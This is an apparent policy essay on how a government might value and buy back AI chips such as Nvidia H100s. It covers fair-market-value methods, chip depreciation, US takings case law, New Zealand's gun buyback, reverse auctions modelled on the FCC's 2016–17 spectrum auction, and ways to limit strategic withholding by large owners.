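If owners can't refuse to sell, someone else has to set the price of their chips. American courts usually aim for fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Valuers can look at what similar goods sell for, work out the cost of a replacement and deduct for age, or add up the income the goods should earn. For an AI chip in late 2026, the highest of these estimates can be more than four times the lowest.

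### Three ways to value one chip

A cloud company might have bought an H100 for $30,000 in late 2024 and run it for two years. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) puts the resale price of an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000 in April 2026, so the chip has lost at most a sixth of its cost. Rents have risen since then, and the resale price may have too.

The market for used AI chips is thin. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that a buyer of a used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and people who can run it, so the likely buyers are mostly the same companies as the likely sellers. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) cautions that the used-chip prices it collected are not records of completed sales. A few deals could change the market price and, if compensation is based on that price, the government's bill for a million chips.

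Prices also differ greatly between countries. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 complete machine 3.4 million, 5090 hundred units 455,000* reports a quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server in September 2026. A server holds eight chips, so the quote works out to roughly $60,000 per chip, including its share of the machine. This is only one quote, but a large gap is unsurprising given American export controls.

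To use replacement cost, a valuer starts with the price of a new chip. Philpot, in *Used GPUs for AI*, gives $25,000 to $40,000 for a new H100 between mid-2024 and early 2026. Suppose it is still $30,000. The usual deduction for age is straight-line depreciation, which takes off the same amount every year:

*value = cost × (1 − age / life)*

With a six-year life, the two-year-old chip is worth $20,000. With a three-year life, it is worth $10,000.

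The government might instead pay a chip's replacement value, which *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) defines as the cost today of the same computing capability. Nvidia's B200 does about twice as much training work as an H100, according to tests that Barkr cites. If a new B200 costs $45,000 (an assumed price), matching an H100's capability costs $22,500. Deducting a third for two years of a six-year life leaves $15,000. The deduction should cover only wear, because the comparison with a B200 already allows for the H100 being out of date.

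The income method values the chip at the present value of what it will earn:

*PV = Σ (rentₜ − running costₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ*

The sum runs over the chip's remaining years, and *r* is the yearly return an investor would want for taking the risk. Silicon Data, a company that tracks chip prices, put the rent of an H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows $2.82. At $2.90 an hour, a chip rented 80% of the time brings in about $20,300 a year. If power, space, staff and a share of the server and network cost $6,300, the chip earns $14,000 in its first year.

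If rents fall by 20% a year, running costs stay the same and the chip has four years left, it would earn $14,000, $9,940, $6,690 and $4,090 in successive years. With *r* at 12%, those sums are worth $12,500, $7,920, $4,760 and $2,600 today, or about $27,800 in total. Other assumptions give very different values.

| Method | Assumption | Value of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | Barkr's price range for April 2026 | $25,000–30,000 |
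| Replacement less depreciation | Six-year life | $20,000 |
| Replacement less depreciation | Three-year life | $10,000 |
| Future rent | Four more years at today's rent | $42,500 |
| Future rent | Four more years, rent falling 20% a year | $27,800 |
| Future rent | Four more years, rent falling 30% a year | $21,800 |
| Future rent | One more year | $12,500 |

On these numbers, people who pay the resale price are behaving as if rents will fall by about a fifth each year. Asking prices in China suggest a slower fall. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports an asking price of 84,000 yuan a month for a server on a five-year lease, only 3.4% less than a one-year lease quoted elsewhere. If rents were going to fall by a fifth each year, a fair five-year price would be about a third below the one-year price. However, nobody had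 yet signed a five-year lease at the quoted price.

The owner and the government would also argue about which rent to use. According to Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 newer Nvidia chips, about twice the hourly price on the open market. Doubling the rent in the example would raise the first year's profit from $14,000 to $34,300, because running costs don't change. The government could reply that Google pays extra for security and scale, which belong to the site, not any one chip.

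A valuation based on rents can fall while one based on resale prices rises. Barkr found that by March 2026, H100 rents had dropped 60% to 70% from their 2024 peak, while its index of resale prices was at a record high.

American courts prefer to value property by comparable sales where they exist. In *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979), the government took three summer camps from a church group, which wanted $5.8 million to build new ones. The Supreme Court held that the group was entitled only to the camps' market value, even though that would not pay for replacements. If the government took a cloud company's H100s, the company probably couldn't insist on the price of new ones either. Google has sold its TPUs to hardly anyone, so a court would have to value them by replacement cost or future income.

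### How long a chip lasts

Assuming a useful life of six years instead of three adds $10 billion to the compensation for a million H100s at $30,000 each. Investors have argued about how long the chips' useful life is since November 2025, when Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the big technology companies of overstating it.

Burry's complaint is about company accounts, in which spreading the cost of a chip over more years lowers the expense and raises the profit reported in each year. According to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*, Burry thinks chips have a product cycle of two to three years and estimates that companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Feeley (2026) notes in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* that Meta had just lengthened the assumed life of most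 of its servers to 5.5 years, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, which its finance chief attributed to the faster pace of AI development in remarks quoted by ARPU. ARPU also reports that the French cloud company Scaleway assumes three years.

Very few chips wear out in three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites an American research cluster where 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s were physically replaced each year. Google shut down its last P100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, nine years after their launch, and Zeoli says they were still working.

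A machine that still works can be worth very little. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) compares AI chips with bitcoin-mining machines, which had an economic life of about 16 months because newer models used so much less electricity. Michael Burry points to the 1960s, when leasing companies bought IBM computers and wrote them off over eight years, while IBM used four. According to *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble* (Asianet Newsable), the computers kept working, but rents collapsed after IBM launched a better model, and by 1970 the leasing companies' shares had fallen by about 80%.

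So far, AI chips have not followed that pattern. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most observers in late 2025 still expected H100 rents to fall steeply as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Instead, between January and October 2026, rents rose by about 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, a version with more memory. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. These figures are from the price tracker Ornn, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A Russian report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200, but it seems to confuse the rise since January with the gap between actual rents and six-year straight-line depreciation.

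Burry attributes the rise to shortages of memory and electricity, which he expects to pass. He also objects to a Silicon Data chart that Nvidia showed investors, in which old chips keep much of their value. He says the chart shows expected rents over an assumed eight-year life, discounted to the present, rather than resale prices. Silicon Data's figures also put the value of a year-old B200 at 58% above its original price, according to 聯合新聞網's *不折舊還愈用愈值錢！輝達B200 GPU目前殘值竟比原價高58%*. If Burry is right about the method, a government that treated such figures as resale prices would unknowingly be using the income method.

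Rental prices in 2026 are strong evidence against a three-year useful life for chips sold between 2020 and 2023. They are much weaker evidence about a chip bought today, which will turn three in late 2029, when the shortages may be over. A government that buys soon would therefore do better to use current market prices than to assume a useful life and calculate the chip's value from it. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* explains that companies choose their depreciation schedules partly to manage taxes and reported profits, so the value in a company's books is weak evidence of what the chip would sell for.

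Straight-line depreciation probably also misrepresents how chips lose value over time. Barkr finds that chips lose 30% to 40% of their list price in the first year and then hold steady for two to four years. A chip with a list price of $30,000 would be worth $18,000 to $21,000 after one year and about the same after three. Six-year straight-line depreciation would value it at $25,000 after one year and $15,000 after three. An agency that let owners choose what to sell at the straight-line prices would mostly get one-year-old chips.

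### Price changes the government caused

A government can push up the price of chips by buying many of them, or push it down by restricting their use. American courts try to exclude some of these effects from compensation.

*United States v. Cors* (1949) concerned a steam tug that the government requisitioned during the Second World War. The government valued the tug at $9,000, but a lower court awarded the owner $15,500, the price of tugs in a market where the government was urgently looking for them. The Supreme Court sent the case back, ruling five to four that the owner could not claim the part of the price that came from the government's own wartime need. A statute on requisitioned ships already contained a similar rule. The owner could still claim any rise in price from ordinary private demand.

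Suppose chips cost $24,000 before a buyback begins and $30,000 when the government decides to seize the rest. If private demand alone would have raised the price to $26,000, the reasoning in *Cors* suggests that owners should get $26,000. Proving that figure would be hard, because chip prices can rise steeply without a buyback. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"* (2026), an H200 server in China cost 2.1 to 2.2 million yuan at the end of 2025 and about 5.75 million by mid-September 2026.

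*Cors* doesn't help a government that buys from willing sellers, since an owner who can get $30,000 elsewhere will turn down $26,000.

In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the Supreme Court decided how to value seized goods that were subject to price controls. The army had requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper in 1944, when the legal maximum price was 6.63 cents a pound. The company wanted 22 cents, arguing that it could have kept the pepper until price controls ended. A lower court awarded 15 cents, but the Supreme Court ruled that the legal maximum was the right measure unless the owner could show special hardship. A higher award would have given owners a reason to hold back goods during the war and wait for the government to seize them.

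If Congress set a maximum price for AI chips, the government could probably pay that price for the ones it took. A use cap leaves the price free, but it can still reduce what a buyer would pay. Suppose a limit on training cut the rent of the H100 in the example from $2.90 to $2.00 an hour. With rents still falling by 20% a year, the chip's value would drop from $27,800 to about $13,300. Its value would fall by more than half, even though rent fell by less than a third, because the running costs stay the same.

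A government might impose the cap first so that it could then buy the chips at half price. If the cap was a lawful safety rule that applied to everyone, a court would probably value the chips with the cap in place, as it values land under existing building rules. However, in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court said that owners should not lose value because of the coming seizure itself. Owners would therefore try to show that the cap and the purchase were parts of one plan, which would be easy if the government had announced both on the same day.

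### Buildings, customers, lenders and guarantees

A data centre whose chips are bought by the government still has a lease, a power contract and staff to pay for. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says ‘You Could Have Heard It First’* (2026) reports that nine technology companies have promised to spend about $3 trillion, mostly on AI infrastructure, including $1.2 trillion on leases that have not started. Many of these agreements are apparently hard to cancel.

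American courts usually exclude lost contracts from compensation, as they do lost businesses. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel below the market price. It lost a large profit when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output, but it received no compensation because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. Compensation would probably also exclude an electricity contract that a data centre no longer needs, or an order for chips that the maker can no longer deliver.

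| Loss | Likely position if the government takes the chips |
|---|---|
| The chips | Market value |
| A building with the same owner | Perhaps its fall in value |
| Leases and power contracts | Nothing |
| Lost profits | Nothing, unless the government takes over the business |
| Prepaid computing time | A refund from the cloud company |
| Loans secured on the chips | Payment from the chip money, before the owner |
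| Nvidia's share of future rent | Nothing |

The possible exception for buildings comes from land cases. When the government takes part of a property, the owner can claim for damage to the rest. A company that owns both the building and the chips could argue that they form one property, while a cloud company that rents its space couldn't. Even then, the damage may be small. Barkr writes that new data centres in the busiest markets wait years for a grid connection, so the owner of an empty hall with power could quickly find another tenant. The hall would be worth much less if the government also banned replacement chips.

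The exception for lost profits comes from *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The army took over a laundry in Omaha for several years, and the Supreme Court held that the owners could claim for the value of their customer base as well as the building and machines. A government that took over a cloud company and kept serving its customers might also have to pay for the business, which would cost more than taking the chips away.

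The value of a chip also depends on whether the government takes it alone or with the equipment around it. In October 2026 a dealer offered 9,600 used A100s in complete racks for $59.7 million, and *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* (Tom's Hardware) estimated that the main components were worth $28.1 million. The difference includes cooling, networking and power supplies, and any profit the dealer hoped to make. An agency that wants only the chips should at least let the owner keep the other parts or pay the owner for them.

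Customers who have paid in advance would normally have to ask the cloud company for a refund. This is fair to the company as long as it receives the full value of the chip, because that value includes the future rent. Suppose a customer has already paid $14,000 for next year. If the cloud company kept that money and also received $27,800 from the government, it would be paid twice for the same year. To avoid this, the purchase contract could let the government hold back part of the price until the company has refunded its customers.

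Lenders with a claim on the chips are paid before the owner. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers had a legal claim on unfinished boats because the builder had not paid them for materials. The government took the boats, which made the claim impossible to enforce, and the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate the suppliers. Courts usually value the property once and divide the money among the claimants, so extra claimants don't increase the total.

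Say the owner of the two-year-old H100 still owes $20,000 on it. At a valuation of $27,500, the lender gets $20,000 and the owner $7,500. At $10,000, the lender gets everything and the owner still owes $10,000. If that pushes the owner into bankruptcy, the lender has to share what is left with suppliers and with customers waiting for refunds. A low valuation of chips could therefore hurt banks and private credit funds as well as AI companies. Barkr reports that these loans usually last three to five years, with larger repayments early on so that the debt falls faster than the value of the chips.

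Lenders can also block a voluntary sale. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that loan agreements at the cloud companies CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale forbid them to sell the servers that the loans paid for. CoreWeave's lenders also agreed to straight-line depreciation to zero over six years, which makes a two-year-old $30,000 chip worth $20,000. An agency would probably get the lender's consent if it offered more than the outstanding debt and paid the lender directly.

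Nvidia has a financial interest in many data centres. By 26 July 2026 it had made $36 billion of commitments to cloud companies, typically for six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. Nvidia guarantees a minimum income from part of a new data centre. If too few customers rent the chips, it covers the shortfall or uses the spare chips itself. If the rent exceeds the minimum, it receives a share of the excess. The guarantee reassures lenders, who might otherwise refuse to finance a building that has no tenants yet.

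How a government reduces compute could determine whether Nvidia has to pay the cloud company. If the government removed the chips, the company could no longer supply the capacity that Nvidia had promised to pay for, so Nvidia would probably owe nothing, although the contracts are not public. If the government instead left the chips in place and capped their use, the company could still supply the capacity but might not have customers for it, and Nvidia would then have to make up the missing revenue. The cap could cost Nvidia billions of dollars that the government would otherwise have paid to owners.

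### A published price list

Valuing every chip separately would take years, so an agency would probably publish a price for each model. New Zealand did this for guns in 2019, after a terrorist attack on two mosques in Christchurch. Parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons, and the police bought them from their owners between July and December.

The government set a base price for each make and model. Owners received 95% of it for a gun in new or nearly new condition, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition. An owner who thought a gun was rare or unusually valuable could pay NZ$138 for an individual valuation. New Zealand's auditor-general later reported that the police had collected or modified about 61,000 guns and would pay about NZ$120 million in compensation, including for parts. Running the scheme cost up to NZ$35 million, nearly twice the original estimate of NZ$18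 million.

Gun owners complained that they got less than the full price even for an unused gun. The government also banned some kinds of ammunition without paying for them, and the Council of Licensed Firearms Owners took it to court. In December an error by a software supplier let a dealer see other owners' personal details, and the police had to take the online system down. Nobody knew how many banned guns there had been, and estimates made for the police ran from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the buyback may have collected anywhere from a quarter of them to nearly all.

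With New Zealand's fractions and a base price of $27,500, an H100 would bring $26,125 in nearly new condition, $19,250 if used and $6,875 if poor. The top two grades differ by $6,875, so an inspector's choice between them could change the payment for a site with 100,000 chips by almost $690 million. Chips are easier to grade than rifles because their speed and memory errors can be measured. The chip marketplace Compute Exchange (2026) uses an independent test to check used chips before a sale. Its chief executive also founded Silicon Data, so a government that relied on both would get its prices and its market from closely connected companies.

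A chip agency would also have to keep its price list up to date. Barkr's resale index rose 7.65% in March 2026. If the agency fixed its prices for five months, as New Zealand did, owners who were free to refuse would stop selling when the market rose, and dealers would buy chips cheaply and resell them to the government when the market fell. New Zealand's police could keep their prices fixed because most owners had no other legal buyer.

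## Setting the price by auction

To publish a price list, the government has to guess what owners will accept. Few owners will sell if the price is too low, and the government will overpay every seller if it is too high. Guessing well is hard because an owner's asking price depends on things only the owner knows, such as how busy the chips are and how badly the company needs cash. The government can get around this by holding an auction, which makes owners compete to sell. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025) add in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* that auctions are faster than separate negotiations and stand up fairly well in court because participation is voluntary.

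### A falling-price auction

A reverse auction has one buyer and many sellers, who compete by accepting lower prices. In the descending-clock version, the buyer starts with a high price and lowers it in rounds. Suppose a government wants 2,000 H100s, and four holders have 1,000 each.

| Holder | Asking price per chip | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20,000 | It is closing and needs cash |
| University | $24,000 | Its chips are idle at night |
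| Small cloud company | $28,000 | It has customers for most of its chips |
| Advertising company | $40,000 | It would have to rebuild its systems |

The government can't see this table. It proceeds as follows:

1. It announces that it wants 2,000 chips and opens at $50,000, which all four holders would accept.
2. It lowers the price by $1,000 a round. In each round, a holder either accepts the new price or leaves for good and keeps its chips.
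3. The advertising company leaves at $40,000 and the cloud company at $28,000.
4. The two remaining holders have exactly 2,000 chips, so the auction stops. The start-up and the university sell at the clearing price of $28,000, and the government pays $56 million.

With a fixed offer of $22,000 a chip, the government would have got only the start-up's chips. At $30,000, three holders would have wanted to sell, and the government would have paid $60 million for the 2,000 chips it needed. If it had known every asking price, it could have offered $24,000 and paid $48 million. The auction is therefore useful mainly to a buyer that doesn't know the asking prices. If the chips were of different models, the clock could show a price per H100-equivalent.

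### One price for everyone, or each seller's own bid

Paying the start-up $28,000 a chip looks wasteful, since it would have accepted $20,000. Under the alternative, pay-as-bid, holders submit sealed bids and each winner receives what it asked for. If all four bid the lowest prices they would accept, the government would pay $44 million instead of $56 million.

Under pay-as-bid, sellers would ask for more than the lowest price they would accept. A start-up that expected the cloud company to ask for about $28,000 would bid $27,000. If the university misjudged the competition and bid $29,000, it would lose to a cloud company that bid $28,500. The government would then pay $55.5 million, almost as much as before, and would have bought chips from a company that needed them more than the university did. In the standard theory, if each holder has one block of chips and asking prices vary independently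 in the same way for everyone, the two rules cost the same on average. Pay-as-bid is easier to defend to voters because no seller gets more than it asked for.

When every winner gets the clearing price, a holder with one block does best by staying in until the price reaches its true asking price. When it leaves affects whether it sells, but not the price it gets. If the university left at $29,000 hoping for a better deal, it would miss a sale at $28,000, which would have gained it $4,000 a chip. If it stayed in below its asking price of $24,000, any extra sales would be at a loss. A holder doesn't need to know anything about the others, which helps small sellers who can't afford an auction consultant.

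This reasoning assumes that holders know what their chips are worth to them. But much of a chip's value is the rent it will earn, which nobody knows in advance, and the holders who stay in the auction longest may simply be the most pessimistic about that rent. A cautious seller might therefore leave early, especially if it sees others leaving.

### Why a large owner holds chips back

Suppose one company owns both the start-up's chips and the university's, with the same asking prices. If it stays in the auction honestly with both blocks, it sells them at $28,000 per chip and makes $8 million on one block and $4 million on the other.

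If the large owner keeps the university's block out of the auction, only three blocks are on offer. The clock stops when the advertising company leaves at $40,000. The large owner sells one block at that price and makes $20 million, and the cloud company sells the other.

| | Honest bidding | One block withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing price | $28,000 | $40,000 |
| Large owner's profit | $12 million | $20 million |
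| Cloud company's profit | none | $12 million |
| Cost to the government | $56 million | $80 million |

The government pays 43% more for the same number of chips, and the cloud company gains more from the trick than the company that played it.

Withholding chips is profitable when an owner gains more from the higher price on the chips it sells than it loses in profit on the chips it withholds. That depends on how many chips the owner has. Suppose a government wants to buy a million H100s, and the clearing price would be $30,000 if no one withheld any. Withholding 100,000 chips raises the price by $900, and withholding fewer raises it proportionally less. Suppose also that the owner would have made a $1,000 profit on each chip it withholds.

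| | Large owner | Small owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it would sell honestly | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Chips it withholds | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Rise in the price | $900 | $90 |
| Gain on the chips it still sells | $360 million | $0.9 million |
| Profit it gives up | $100 million | $10 million |

The large owner gains $260 million and the small one loses $9.1 million. The government pays $900 million more for its million chips. Pay-as-bid doesn't solve this, because a company that knows the government needs its chips can put a high bid on all of them.

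### The American broadcast auction

The largest test of these ideas so far is the sale of American television frequencies in 2016 and 2017. Phones needed more radio spectrum, and television stations held some of the best of it, although only about 10% of households with a television still used an aerial in 2010. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, proposed to buy licences from stations and sell the frequencies to phone companies. Congress authorised the plan in 2012.

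The FCC ran a reverse auction to buy spectrum from stations and an ordinary auction to sell it to phone companies. Each station's licence covered 6 megahertz (MHz). A station could go off the air, move to a less valuable frequency band, or share a channel with another station.

The FCC also needed its spectrum in one continuous block across the country, so it had to move many of the stations that stayed on the air. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives the example of a station that had to move from channel 51 to channel 41. Without the power to move stations, the government would have had to buy out nearly every station. But neighbouring stations can't share a channel without interfering with each other, so some stations were much harder to fit in than others.

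To reflect this, the FCC quoted each station its own price:

*price = base price × 17.253 × √(population reached × number of conflicts)*

A station's number of conflicts is the number of restrictions it would place on other stations' channels. The base price started at 900, so the opening offer for the station with the highest score was $900 million. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) found in simulations that this scoring significantly reduced the cost.

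As *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017) explains, each station either accepted the price it was quoted or left the auction with a guarantee of an interference-free channel, so it didn't have to name a price itself. The FCC then lowered the base price and asked again. Whenever a station left, software checked whether there would still be room for each of the others. If there wasn't room for one, the FCC had to buy it, and its price stopped falling.

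Once the FCC knew how much the TV stations wanted for their spectrum, it asked the phone companies for bids. If the bids didn't cover the cost, the FCC reduced the amount of spectrum it aimed to buy and tried again.

| Stage | Target | Stations wanted | Phone companies offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
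| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

The first figure shocked people who followed the industry. TV Technology's *126 MHz Cleared at $86 Billion* quotes a Wells Fargo analyst whose firm had expected $35 billion. The FCC had set high opening prices to attract broadcasters. A consultant quoted in TV Technology's *FCC Reverse Auction Stage II Closes at $54.6B* blamed these prices for locking in many stations at high cost early on.

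Between the first stage and the last, the FCC's target fell by a third and the cost of meeting it fell by 88%. To clear 126 MHz, the FCC had to buy some very valuable stations and stop lowering prices while they were still high for all the other stations. At 84 MHz, it could do without the valuable stations and keep lowering the price for the rest. The phone companies' offers barely changed, and observers mostly attribute the smaller target to weak demand from these companies.

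The auction could finish only if bids covered the payments to stations, $1.75 billion to help other stations change channels, and the FCC's own costs, a total of just over $12 billion according to TV Technology's *Final Stage Auction Rule Met at $18.2 Billion*. The bids also had to reach a minimum price in the 40 largest areas. The auction closed on 30 March 2017. Next TV's *Auction Gavel Lands With a Thud* gives the broadcasters' total as $10,054,676,822. Phone companies got 70 of the 84 MHz, and the rest went to buffer zones and unlicensed uses. The FCC bought out 175 stations, of which 145 went off the air and 30 changed bands. The FCC official Gary Epstein said the auction raised $19.8 billion in gross revenue and contributed more than $7 billion to reducing the deficit.

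A chip buyback would not have buyers lined up, as the phone companies were, to pay for what it bought. If the agency retired the chips, it would have no bids from buyers to show that $86 billion was too much, so it would need to set a budget before the auction. It could still copy the practice of finding the cost of several targets before choosing one. A compute reserve that leased its chips to approved users could also limit its purchases to what the expected fees would pay for.

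### How much withholding cost the FCC

Many television companies own several stations, and the FCC's rules let them sell some and keep others. Doraszelski, Seim and their co-authors Michael Sinkinson and Peichun Wang estimated how much the FCC could have lost as a result. They studied 1,670 stations belonging to 482 owners.

The researchers first estimated what each station was worth to its owner, using advertising revenue, industry accounts and past sale prices. They then ran a simplified version of the auction on a computer, with 100 different sets of plausible values. In one version, owners withdrew each station when the price fell to its value. In the other, a company with several stations in the same local market could keep some of them out of the auction. The researchers looked for every equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which no company could do better by changing only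 its own.

| Target | Cost with honest bidding | Cost with withholding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz | $15.8 billion | $22.5 billion | 42.4% |
| 84 MHz | $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion | 13.5% |

Withholding mattered less at the lower target because the remaining stations had similar values, so losing one hardly changed the price. Companies with only one station in a market gained almost as much as the others, 40.5% at the higher target and 12.9% at the lower one. At 84 MHz, companies needed to withhold only about 29 of the 498 stations that shared a market with another station of the same owner.

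In one simulation of Philadelphia at the higher target, the investment-backed company NRJ kept a small station out of the auction and gave up a profit of about $41 million, but the price of its other station rose by about $52 million. Other stations' prices also rose, so the FCC's bill for the city went from $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion.

The actual behaviour of NRJ and two other private-equity companies fits this pattern. Before the auction, the three bought 48 stations for at least $380 million. They sold only 19 to the FCC, though people had assumed they planned to sell it all 48, and soon afterwards sold another 26 to other buyers at a loss. One of the three, OTA Broadcasting, had bought 23 stations for $79 million and received $441 million from the FCC for ten. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the companies withheld stations on purpose, since some stations may just have failed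 to sell at the final price.

The percentages are rough. The model predicted that the FCC would pay $2.8 billion for 84 MHz, but the FCC paid $10.1 billion. Part of the gap arises because the model assumed that every eligible station took part, when only about 54% of those studied did. With the real participants, the predicted cost rose to $4.8 billion and the effect of withholding fell to 9.8%. Doraszelski and colleagues think they understated the effect of withholding, because they mostly ignored companies that owned stations in neighbouring markets. Low turnout increased the predicted cost by nearly 70%, much more than withholding did, so a chip agency should probably make attracting sellers its first concern.

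It is also unclear whether withholding reduced the amount of spectrum the FCC could buy. *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, the researchers' summary for a general audience in Microeconomic Insights, suggests that it may have. Their paper is more doubtful, and the figures support that doubt. At 108 MHz, the stations wanted twice what the phone companies offered. Even if withholding had inflated that price by 42%, honest bids would have totaled about $28 billion, well above the $19.7 billion on offer. Without withholding, though, the FCC might have met a target between 84 and 108 MHz.

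### What this means for cloud companies

Ownership of chips is much more concentrated than ownership of television stations, since five companies hold most of the world's AI compute. But one H100 can replace another, while a television station in the wrong place can block the plan for a whole city. When the researchers relaxed the interference rules for Philadelphia, stations became easier to substitute for one another, and withholding raised the cost by less.

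Withholding, like holding out, is mainly a problem for large purchases. The holders outside the five had roughly 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a government that wanted 8 million would have to buy from at least one of the five. The five would know this and could refuse to sell for less than the highest price the government would pay.

Five companies could also coordinate more easily than 482. The FCC forbade bidders to communicate and told each of them very little about how the auction was going. A chip agency could do the same, but the large cloud companies already watch one another's spending closely and could guess much of what they weren't told.

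### Ways to limit withholding

The simplest protection is a ceiling price. In the example with four blocks of chips, a ceiling of $30,000 would remove the large owner's reason to withhold a block. It would sell the other block at $30,000 and make $10 million, less than the $12 million it makes by selling both honestly. Germany set ceilings in its auctions to close coal plants. But a ceiling can be too low. At $22,000, the government in the example would get half the chips it wanted. The resale price of used chips gives an agency a reasonable starting point, which the FCC didn't have for television stations. An agency also has to be willing to buy fewer chips if the ceiling turns out to be too low, or owners will wait for it to rise.

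Doraszelski and colleagues propose a rule for companies with several stations. A company that withheld a station would also have to withhold any of its stations with a higher score in the FCC's price formula, which are usually the ones it most wants to sell. In their simulations, this removed 89% of the extra cost at the higher target and 71% at the lower one, though they leave open whether courts would uphold it. The rule would work less well for chips. An agency could use it to stop a company from withholding old chips while selling new ones, but it would not stop a company from withholding 100,000 of its 500,000 identical H100s.

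Limits on joint ownership would have a similar gap. The rule against paying for chips bought after the announcement would also keep out speculators like the three television investors, but those three owned only about 4% of the stations held by companies with more than one. Most of the concentration was older and unrelated to the auction, as it is among cloud companies.

The agency could also require each owner to offer all of its chips or none. In the example, the large owner would sell both blocks. But Google would be very unlikely to offer all of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, so the rule would keep it out of the auction. A better rule would require each company to offer a fixed share of its chips, say 5%, and let it name one price for the whole block. The company could not then use some of its chips to raise the price of others, but it could still ask too much for the block.

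Another solution is to change how much large owners receive. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that people bid honestly if their own bids don't affect what they are paid. The government would pay each owner what replacing that owner's chips would have cost at the other holders' asking prices. In the example, the replacements for the large owner's two blocks would come from the cloud company at $28,000 a chip and the advertising company at $40,000, so the owner would receive $68 million. That is less than the $80 million that withholding costs the government, and the owner makes $24 million instead of $20 million. But few governments would want to defend paying the biggest companies the highest price per chip. The large owner would receive an average of $34,000 a chip, while the start-up and the university would each have received $28,000 if they had still been separate.

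Finally, the government could hold an auction for small owners and bargain with the five largest separately. The auction would show what chips are worth to sellers who can't manipulate the price, and officials could use that figure in the negotiations. They could also make the five companies compete with one another, as long as they didn't need chips from all of them. This is slower than a single auction, and each company would know far more about its own chips than the officials would. It still seems the most practical choice for a large purchase, because a company whose chips the government can't do without has bargaining power under any rules. For a small purchase, an ordinary auction with a ceiling should be enough.

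### Kremer's random sale

The economist Michael Kremer faced a related problem with patents. A patent lets an inventor charge high prices for a new medicine, and a government could lower those prices by buying the patent and letting anyone make the drug. But each patent is unique and most have no market price. Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, proposed finding the price by asking the inventor's competitors:

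1. Other companies submit sealed bids for the patent.
2. The government offers the inventor a price based on these bids, for example the third-highest bid times a fixed markup. The inventor may refuse.
3. If the inventor accepts, the government draws lots. Usually it gives the patent to the public.
4. In a small share of cases, it sells the patent to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid.

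The random sale gives companies a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth. Without it, a competitor could bid any amount, since it would never have to pay. Because the sale might happen, a company risks buying the patent at a loss if it bids too much and missing a bargain if it bids too little.

Kremer suggested a markup of at least two, mainly because inventions are worth much more to society than to their inventors. A government that wants fewer chips has no such reason to pay double. But the markup also helps because inventors know more about their patents than bidders do, which makes bidders suspect that any patent for sale is worth less than it looks. In one of Kremer's examples, bidders offer the lowest possible value and no inventor sells when there is no markup, while a markup of two leads bidders to offer the average value and every inventor to sell. An agency can test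 a chip's speed and memory, so a small markup would probably be enough.

Suppose an agency wants 100,000 H100s and divides them into 20 batches of 5,000. For one batch, the three highest bids are $30,000, $29,000 and $27,000 a chip. The agency adds a 10% markup to the $27,000 bid and offers the owner $29,700 a chip. It then sells one of the 20 batches, chosen at random, and retires the others.

The retired batches would distort these bids. Bidders know they will receive a batch only after the agency has removed the other 95,000 chips, and if that makes chips scarcer, they will bid more than the chips are worth today. Kremer dealt with a similar problem for competing medicines, where bidders would pay less for one patent if they expected a rival drug to become free for anyone to make. He proposed a single random draw for all the patents concerned. For chips, the agency would either sell all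 20 batches or retire all 20. Bidders would then value the chips as if none of the 100,000 had been removed, but the programme would have a one-in-twenty chance of retiring nothing.

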